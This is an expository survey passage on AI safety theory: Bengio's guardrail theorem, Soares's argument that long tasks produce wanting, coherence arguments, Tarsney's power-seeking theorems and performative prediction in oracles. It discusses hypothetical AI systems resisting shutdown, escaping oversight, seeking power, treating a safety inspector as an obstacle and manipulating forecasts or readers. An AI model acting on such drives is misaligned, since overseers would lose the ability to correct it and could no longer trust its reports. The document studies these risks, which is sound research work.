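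The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. The theorem then groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training loss. It uses two quantities:

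- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random initial settings.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance of getting a dangerous network is an average over the bands, so it can't be larger than that. If one network in a billion were dangerous in each band and training made such networks at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

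The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared this with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, someone playing at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail that must misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before a mental-health chatbot does severe damage. If each mistake has a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

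That figure treats the mistakes as independent. Bengio and colleagues call it an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is less reassuring if the mistakes are correlated. A Predictor with a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, might make all 10,000 mistakes together.

The game of Go also shows why rarity is not enough. Winning strategies are just as rare when engineers train a program to win, yet training finds them because each win or loss indicates how to adjust the program. Consequence invariance is meant to keep any such signal about harm out of training, and whether it does depends on C_bad.

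### How much depends on training

An appendix to the 2026 paper works out the rarity of dangerous Predictors in an idealised case. It treats a Predictor's errors on all possible questions as a single arrow in a space with d dimensions, equally likely to point in any direction. Only m of those dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the arrow's squared length lies in them, and the Predictor is dangerous if the share reaches some threshold v. The fraction of dangerous Predictors is then at most

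exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))])

With 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for harm, the average share of error in the harmful dimensions is 0.01. At a threshold of 0.05, a dangerous Predictor has five times that average share. The term in square brackets is about 0.0413, which makes the exponent −206.5 and the fraction about 10⁻⁹⁰.

Training adds to this exponent because it can make dangerous Predictors up to e^K times as common within a band, where K is the appendix's enrichment exponent. (Further terms cover a biased starting distribution and the number of different ways to cause the harm, and both are zero here.) If K is 200, the exponent rises to −6.5, and the bound on the risk rises from practically zero to roughly one in 600.

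An enrichment of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, is less implausible than it sounds, because Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions that matter for harm. This example has 100 such dimensions, so a K of 200 is only twice their number.

They also expect the real number of dimensions to be astronomically large, which may or may not help. With a million dimensions and the same threshold of 0.05, the exponent is about −131,000, and a K of 200 makes no difference. But suppose the harm requires errors of a fixed size on the same 100 questions. Adding other questions, each with an error of the usual size, makes those 100 errors a smaller share of the total error, so the threshold falls. At 0.0005, which is again five times the average share, the exponent is only −202. A K of 200 then removes nearly all the protection, however many harmless questions there are.

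The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how training behaves, because the theorem takes a limit on C_bad as a premise. Consequence invariance makes that premise more plausible but doesn't prove it. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training does respond to. The paper applies the same reasoning to a hidden inner optimiser, which would have to produce the same pattern of coordinated errors to cause harm.

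Researchers could at least test this assumption by training many networks to the same loss and checking whether anything that training responds to, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, also predicts a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour. They could also search a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it.

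Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument that doesn't use C_bad, for anyone who rejects the premise about it. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct Bayesian answers, and the system is then as safe as a guardrail that uses those answers. However, the argument describes a limit that no actual network reaches.

### What the argument leaves open

The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap because the rest of the design relies on accurate records. If contextualisation records a false claim as fact, the Predictor will treat it as true.

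The claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and the paper leaves ordinary honest mistakes out of its safety argument. It also measures danger by the Bayesian answers rather than by the real world. If the data contain no hint that an action is hazardous, a flawless Predictor will approve it, and this is not a failure under the theorem. The guardrail checks single answers, which does not establish whether many acceptable answers could add up to something harmful. Bengio and colleagues treat the absence of such cumulative harm as a separate condition that designers have to check or assume.

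The argument also does not cover interactions between several Predictors, agents that people build on the Predictor with good intentions, or misuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and suggest barring public users from asking how agents would behave. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper, presents the argument as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

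### When a classifier becomes a player

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no preference among its categories. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this line is too sharp. Someone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, then turn it into a player just by labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". The reader argued that because nothing inside the model would change, looking like a non-agent from one point of view shows very little about whether it is an agent.

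Another participant, speaking personally and not for the paper, replied that agents are worrying because of how they select their outputs. An agent picks whatever output leads to the outcome it wants, so it has to choose differently when people would respond differently. An oracle answers by a standard, such as truth, that doesn't depend on how people respond.

To test this in the chess case, suppose the user announces that they will now play whichever move gets the lowest grade. A system that wanted to win would give its best move the lowest grade. A classifier would go on grading as before, and the user would lose. Together, the classifier and the rule "play the top move" make up a chess player, but anyone can stop it by changing the rule, and the classifier won't change its grades to compensate.

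In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry that a system has to be active to be competitive. Their design separates the part that acts from the part that must stay honest. The whole system may have goals, provided they are in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. The paper does not discuss the chess example, but the same reasoning would imply that the classifier and the rule together are an agent, and that this does not make the classifier itself an agent.

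If that is right, the objection applies to how people use the Predictor, not to the Predictor itself. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that many people will want to use an oracle in the most obvious way, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. The safety of that arrangement depends on the scaffold, which the theorem does not cover.

The 2025 paper said the system would lack awareness of its own situation. The original critic also doubted this, because such a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. The objection partly holds for the later design, which requires the Predictor to model the effects of its own published answers and relies on training to keep that knowledge from becoming a motive.

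### Competitiveness, timing and tests

Another doubt in the LessWrong discussion is that, because agency is useful, an AI built without it may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, such as the ability to cure cancer. If more computing power also makes agency more likely to emerge, the safer method could lose some of its advantage. The participant who raised this thought it might take experiments to find out which effect is larger.

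Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor need not be weaker than a language model. Contextualisation adds information to the text without removing any, so a good Predictor could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from the contextualised text. They describe this as a requirement for the system's developers, and have not shown that current training methods meet it.

Cost matters especially for the use LawZero promotes most, checking the actions of other companies' AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, or that system may find a way around it. Scientist AI would therefore have to match the most capable agents in the world.

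In the 2025 paper, Bengio's group anticipates that there may not be time to complete the full design. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail, and the long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch. But the group thinks existing models have already absorbed human goals, and the formal argument applies to a Predictor that does not start from such a model. The guardrail could therefore be ready sooner, but it has less theoretical support.

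Experiments so far support only parts of the design. In earlier work, Bengio and others trained networks to sample causal theories roughly in proportion to their Bayesian weight. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, these methods had worked only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a network far smaller than a frontier model to write. The 2026 paper is theoretical, and proposes experiments but reports none on a trained Predictor. One is to ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check whether the answers differ as they should. Another is to fine-tune an ordinary language model on contextualised data. This would not meet the conditions of the safety argument, but it could show whether the method makes a model more honest or better at reasoning.

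## The case that capability brings goals with it

porby and Bengio's group both think a system can be highly capable without pursuing anything. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this stops being possible once tasks become long and hard enough. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, argues that finishing such tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact about a system.

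### Getting past obstacles

Suppose an AI system has six months to get a footbridge built. In the second week, surveyors find that one bank is softer than expected. In the second month, the steel supplier goes bankrupt. Later, the council refuses a permit, and a flood washes away the scaffolding. No plan written on the first day could cover all of this, so the system has to notice each setback, work out what it means for the bridge, and find another way to get it built. If the system dropped the project to study steel markets when the supplier went bankrupt, the bridge would not get built.

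Small lapses add up over a long project. If each project has 50 setbacks and the system returns to its original target after each one with probability 0.9, it will finish about one project in 200, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. With a probability of 0.99 it will finish about 60% of them, and with 0.999 about 95%. Selecting systems that finish long projects therefore means selecting systems that keep returning to the same target.

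Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. In an illustration he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. By this standard a good chess program already wants checkmate to some extent, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. Soares thinks the link between long tasks and wanting is almost a tautology.

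Soares was answering people who took language models as evidence against the older warnings about AI agents, because the models were clever and didn't seem to want much. In 2023 the models were also bad at long projects, and Soares expected them to want more as they got better at such projects. A later reviewer of his essay wrote that the same limitation relieves people worried about AI, because models don't doggedly pursue long-term goals, and disappoints investors, because models can't found and run a company. People are working hard to remove that limitation, and if they succeed, the relief will have been premature.

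Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want things that used to serve that end, such as good meals and admiring friends, and many now use birth control to avoid having children. A system trained to complete engineering projects might likewise acquire a mix of aims that only happened to accompany completing them. If its developers noticed this and tried to shut it down, its skill at overcoming obstacles would help it get past them too.

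Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book still uses "wanting" in the behavioural sense. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a critical review on a computer science blog, describes the third chapter as arguing that an AI has no desires of its own but that people can reason about it as though it did. The reviewer questions this step in particular. Soares also used the comparison with evolution on the podcast Clearer Thinking, to explain why he isn't reassured by chatbots that seem to be trying to help.

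### Choosing what to think about

Soares's argument concerns systems that act over months. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had earlier made a related argument about oracles, which only answer questions. Yudkowsky argues that an oracle needs goals "in order to decide how to think". An oracle asked what causes a disease has to decide which evidence to look for, how to condense what it learns, and which answer to give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Yudkowsky says that the oracle must also improve its own source code to become superhuman. Finding a good answer, or a change that improves the code, among so many possibilities takes a powerful optimisation process.

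He also thought that a crude goal of answering questions could be disastrous. An oracle with that goal might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are quick to answer.

A system needs some way to select good answers from all the bad ones, but training can do much of this selection before anyone asks a question. The remaining choices need not involve preferences about the world. A chess program selects which lines of play to examine more deeply, and a route planner compares thousands of routes, without either trying to obtain a faster computer. A system would try to do that only if its options for thinking better included getting more hardware, data or time.

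Some items on Yudkowsky's list do give an oracle such options, since gathering new evidence and rewriting its own code are actions. His argument is therefore strong against an oracle that manages its own research and much weaker against a trained predictor that uses a fixed amount of computation for each answer. The Scientist AI design leaves searches and experiments to code that people can audit, which is one way to keep those options from the predictor.

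### Money pumps and expected utility

A third argument starts from consistency. Suppose an agent prefers a ticket to Oslo over one to Rome, Paris over Oslo, and Rome over Paris, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with a ticket to Rome and $100. A trader swaps its Rome ticket for one to Oslo, then Oslo for Paris, then Paris for Rome, charging $1 each time. The agent now has the ticket it started with and $97. After 33 rounds of this, which economists call a money pump, it has the same ticket and $1.

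John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences have a simple form if they meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). Its preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). If it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). And mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which it prefers (independence). The theorem is that such an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function u, with

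L preferred to M exactly when Σ p_L(o) u(o) > Σ p_M(o) u(o)

where p_L(o) is the probability of outcome o under gamble L. The numbers come from the agent's own choices. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, an outcome has utility 0.7 when the agent would as readily take it for certain as take a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

Some researchers infer from this that capable systems will have goals. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses the version of this argument that Yudkowsky defended, that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". An agent that violates the coherence conditions loses something by its own standards. Training that scores final results will penalise such losses, and a clever agent may remove them itself. An agent much smarter than people could presumably spot any exploitable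 inconsistency in itself that they could. So a very capable agent should look to people like an expected-utility maximiser, which sounds like something that has goals.

Money pumps don't support all four conditions equally well. In a discussion of *Why not subagents*, a commenter denies that acting like an expected-utility maximiser is the only way to avoid such losses. An agent can violate completeness and still avoid them. Suppose it has no preference between Rome and Oslo, even when a $10 voucher is added to the Rome ticket. It might swap Rome with the voucher for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without it, losing the voucher. But it can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Nobody can exploit it then, though it still has no utility function that ranks Rome against Oslo. The commenter accepts that someone who optimises a short-sighted agent from outside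 can sometimes improve its results by committing it in advance to trades that fill in the missing preferences.

### Whether coherence pushes towards goals

Rohin Shah's objection applies even if every condition holds. He points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which porby also concedes. For example, a robot might lie on the floor and twitch. A utility function could give one point for every moment at which a robot does exactly what this one would do after the same history, and nothing otherwise. Over 1,000 moments the twitching robot scores 1,000, and a robot that departs from this pattern even once scores at most 999. The twitching robot is a perfect expected-utility maximiser, yet it will never gather resources or resist being switched off. Since the theorem is compatible with every behaviour, we cannot predict from it alone that an intelligent system will pursue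 anything.

The same freedom limits the money pump argument. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. Similarly, the ticket trader exploits the agent only if the agent cares about which ticket it ends up with and not about the pleasure of swapping.

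Even people who dislike Shah's conclusion tend to accept this logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Ngo thought Shah was broadly correct but that the matter was more complicated than Shah had made it.

Grace has two answers. One is that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically rules out, but people need to know what it makes more likely. The other is that coherence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on how it behaves. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple settle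 their conflict.

Her more practical example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something close to the original $5 membership. Although an observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases, it has a reason by its own standards to change if it is built to get its user a good membership and save money but weighs those aims differently from one offer to the next. Its designers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program that wastes less may replace it.

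Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed on average. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then want much the same things as before but pursue them harder, because it will waste less effort working against itself.

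She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and she notes that they still fail a test devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the second. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 u($1m) is greater than 0.10 u($5m), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

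Grace's other reservation, which matters more for predictors, is that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. She adds that its makers' preferences and competition could still push it in a similar direction.

This is close to porby's reply that a predictor can be perfectly coherent about its outputs without having preferences about the world. A predictor's probabilities can be incoherent. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that tomorrow will be wet and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will be dry. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is wet and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is dry, and would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and prediction training will tend to correct it. That correction improves the system's probabilities without giving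 it a preference about whether it rains.

Grace and porby can therefore both be right. Pressure toward coherence may turn weak, conflicting goals into strong, consistent ones, but only in a system that already has some goals, and prediction training may not produce them. The pressure would affect an assistant that has picked up a few lasting preferences from reinforcement learning, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent such models' choices are.

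### What a system with goals would do

Most of the danger from unwanted goals comes from what they have in common. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it has been destroyed, so it has a reason to survive whichever it was built to do. Money, information and computing power are useful for almost any goal. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of this idea as the leading one, but disputes its use in arguments for catastrophic risk.

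At least one item on the usual list of instrumental goals is disputed. Bostrom and others expect agents to protect their final goals from change, because a paperclip maximiser that stopped valuing paperclips would make fewer of them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out when an agent would want power. He models an agent's situation as a branching tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy assigns probabilities to those outcomes, and he calls each such assignment a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes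 alike, give every region of possible utility functions a nonzero probability, and have zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally.

In the simplest case, one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to take the option with more power. Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice among A, B and C. If there are no ties, C is the agent's favourite a third of the time, and it takes the second door. Otherwise both doors are equally good and it picks at random. It therefore takes the second door with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

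The result is stronger when extra power improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money might. Suppose an agent can aim for any one of three outcomes and get it 60% of the time, with a 20% chance of each of the others. With more money, it would succeed 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of each of the others. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.7 without the money and 0.85 with it. Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose the more powerful position in such cases with probability 1. It will also take risks to gain power. The agent in this example would accept up to about a 17% chance of its worst outcome to get the money, since 0.83 × 0.85 is still slightly more than 0.7.

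He argues that survival largely fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could have roughly reproduced by surviving and doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney tries a looser measure that compares the shape of an agent's range of possible outcomes and ignores which outcomes they are. This measure predicts less. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The measure counts going down as conferring more power, because it offers the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus a second lottery. But agents will go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if they prefer outcome 2, so a random agent is equally likely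 to do either.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that predicts behaviour in this way can rank every pair of options, so people who don't know an agent's goals often won't be able to tell which choice counts as seeking power. He expects the idea to predict more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and those cases include the situations people fear most.

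His analysis assumes agents that maximise expected utility, and he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce them. He also excludes agents that value all outcomes equally, because he says they in effect have no final goals. So the theorems describe what follows if a system has goals, but give no reason to think that a predictor has any.

### Which system the goals belong to

porby accepts much of Soares's argument. He agrees that a system which keeps returning to a target will usually reach it more reliably than one that doesn't. He also agrees that heavy optimisation for rare and distant rewards is likely to produce such systems, with targets that nobody chose. He parts from Soares over what has to do the wanting.

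He makes a comparison with a calculator, which maps inputs to outputs and is unaffected by anything else. An engineer could build one into a machine that pursues some goal in the world. The machine as a whole would be an agent, but the calculator inside it would still be the same tool.

The footbridge project could use a simple program that keeps the instruction "get the footbridge built" in a file. Every morning the program gives a predictor the instruction, the project's records and the latest news, and prompts it for the best next step. Other software sends the emails and places the orders. The whole arrangement recovers from bankruptcies and floods, so by Soares's definition it wants the bridge. But the lasting aim is in the file, and the predictor only answers about 180 separate questions. If someone changes the file on day 90 to "get the footbridge removed", the predictor will plan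 the demolition just as capably.

Soares's other example of a long task, a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, can be divided in the same way. The writer decides on the ending, writes it down, and refers to the note while writing each chapter. And some hard tasks involve little like a real-world setback. A predictor could calculate the loads on a bridge without having to deal with a supplier.

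So the long-task argument shows that the whole system has goals in the behavioural sense, but leaves open whether the predictor does. People who side with Soares can reply that anyone who accepts this has conceded his point. A system that wants whatever it is instructed to want would be much safer than one with fixed aims of its own, but it would still want things. On this reading, the dispute is about whether people will stay in control of what the system aims at, which is the subject of Soares's second claim, not his first.

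The location of the goal also makes little difference to the people the system might harm. If the bridge-building system treats a safety inspector as an obstacle, he isn't protected by the fact that one component has no preferences. Comparing the predictor to a calculator also understates its role. A calculator does sums for a machine whose plans come from somewhere else, whereas this predictor does nearly all the planning and the file supplies only four words. The predictor works out that the inspector could delay the project, and it may suggest a way around him.

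Training can also move a goal from the notes file into the model itself. Suppose developers run thousands of projects and reward the model whenever one succeeds. The rewards change the model's weights but not the file. A model that continues a project even when the notes are garbled or incomplete will succeed more often, so training may build into the model some of the persistence that used to depend on the file.

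porby's chess and antichess example suggests a partial defence. If some projects put up bridges and others take them down, a fixed liking for bridges will cost the model rewards, and training will make that preference depend on the instruction. But the same reasoning gives cause for concern about instrumental goals. Nearly every project goes better if the system keeps running and keeps its access to money and tools. A preference for those things would help with bridges and demolitions alike, so varied tasks would not train it away. Developers would have to include cases in which the system does better by stopping when someone tells it to.

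A reviewer of Soares's essay thought that even if a system comes to want long-term outcomes, doom doesn't follow, and he listed three ways to avoid it. The system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when the two conflict. It might be built so that its desires never extend to turning against its overseers, an approach he considered sound in principle but doubtful in practice. Or people might decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, and instead use oracles, which only answer questions, while humans make the decisions. This last option would keep the predictor separate from the goal, but it would give up the autonomy that makes agents commercially valuable.

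## When a prediction changes what it predicts

An oracle leaves decisions to people, but people base some of those decisions on its answers. If a bank forecasts that a borrower will probably default and charges more interest to cover the risk, the higher payments make a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Rewarding a predictor for accuracy might then also reward it for influencing outcomes, and training could give it a reason to care what happens in the world.

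Let f(p) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast is self-consistent if it is still right once people have reacted to it:

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. Suppose depositors read a newspaper's forecast of whether their bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 0.5, most leave their money in the bank, and the probability of a run is 0.3. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they hurry to withdraw, and the probability is 0.95. Both 0.3 and 0.95 are fixed points, so an honest forecaster could publish either.

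The two forecasts have different expected losses, in nats:

- forecast 0.3: −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.61
- forecast 0.95: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

A panic that is almost certain to happen is easier to predict than a calm that might not, so an editor who tries several forecasters and keeps the one with the best record will tend to keep the one who predicts the panic.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is the best-known source of this worry. As *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes it, people set up a forecasting system to be as accurate as possible, and it interferes with the world in ways they did not intend. Its forecasts move share prices and votes, and it may nudge people into being more predictable. The characters disagree about how far this will go, and the story does not settle who is right.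 An intern points out that several forecasts could each come true, so the system has to pick one somehow. A mathematician answers that training only moves each output towards what actually happened, which is different from searching for outputs that score well.

### Scores that favour a false forecast

People who pay forecasters often use a proper scoring rule, such as predictive loss or squared error. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

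Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show what happens without that assumption. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p after the forecaster announces p. Only a forecast of 0.75 matches the resulting probability, and its average squared error is 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 0.83 instead, the coin lands heads about 77% of the time, and the average squared error falls to 0.1833. This forecast is wrong, but it scores better because announcing it makes the coin more predictable.

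In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues modelled forecasters whose influence on events varies smoothly and at random. They proved that the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast brings only a tiny penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. The effect on the outcome grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it.

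The error is small when the influence is weak. For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the truth by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the coin, this limit is 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07, and the best-scoring forecast is exactly that far from the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. In 948 randomly generated cases, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart.

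Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent, but they reward accuracy very unevenly. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

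A rule that made forecasters honest could still leave them with a preference about the world. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a yes-or-no question has several self-consistent answers, their rules favour either the highest or the lowest probability. In the bank example, an honest forecaster could therefore have a reason to want the panic.

### Incentives that a learner may not find

An incentive matters only if training responds to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner does not learn a behaviour that would improve its score. The paper introduces two tests so simple that a learner able to respond to the incentive almost certainly would.

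In the first test, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is always zero. If its guess for one number goes above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. The predictor can therefore accept a larger error now to make its later task easier. In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting scores half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. Its training counts only the current round, so a learner that works as intended will defect.

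Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, either by making bad guesses that simplified the next round or by cooperating with their future selves. The loss and the reward had not changed, but the added selection favoured learners that had made their own task easier.

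Some learners failed even when trained only on immediate rewards, so such training doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore later ones. Population-based training produced cooperation when it selected learners after every round, probably because a learner that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before and was benefiting from it. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between learners.

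The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and those who liked its choices came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. It caused this additional change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and less accurate ones changed their users less than ordinarily trained recommenders did. This fits the worry that influence grows with capability, although the simulation is small and Krueger and colleagues built the influence into it.

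They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from a change it made. It nearly eliminated the failures in the two simple tests, except in some small populations, but did not work well in the recommender.

### Answers that nobody reads

Another remedy is to reward a predictor only when its answer cannot influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat the oracle as a superintelligent agent that will manipulate its users if that increases its reward. In their "counterfactual oracle" design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down without any reward before reading its answer. Manipulating readers therefore cannot increase its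 reward, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. One of these companies makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast. If investors read it, the profit is 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but it was wrong whenever people did. If investors read a forecast of 6, the company makes 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

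People sometimes want this inaccuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning should become false because people act on it. Someone who asks what will go wrong next year wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the random event hides one in a hundred, it gets about one training example per hundred questions. The automatic system must also be able to check the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. When an answer is hidden, the operators cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hidden answers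 exist only in the oracle's model of the world, so nobody has to discard real ones.

A forecaster can also make its answer conditional on what people do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 case forecast. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast puts the probability of a surge above one half, and distancing always prevents the surge. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the surge and a low one allows it. But a forecast of a surge without distancing and no surge with it is correct whatever the officials do.

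Ordinary scoring rules do not reliably reward such forecasts, because only one of the two parts can be checked against what happens. Suppose a surge has a probability of 0.4 with distancing and 0.95 without it. If a forecaster reports both figures honestly, officials will choose distancing, and the forecaster's expected loss will be 0.67. If the forecaster instead claims that distancing would raise the probability to 0.99, officials will do nothing, so the false figure will never be tested. The forecast of 0.95 will be accurate, and the expected loss will be 0.20.

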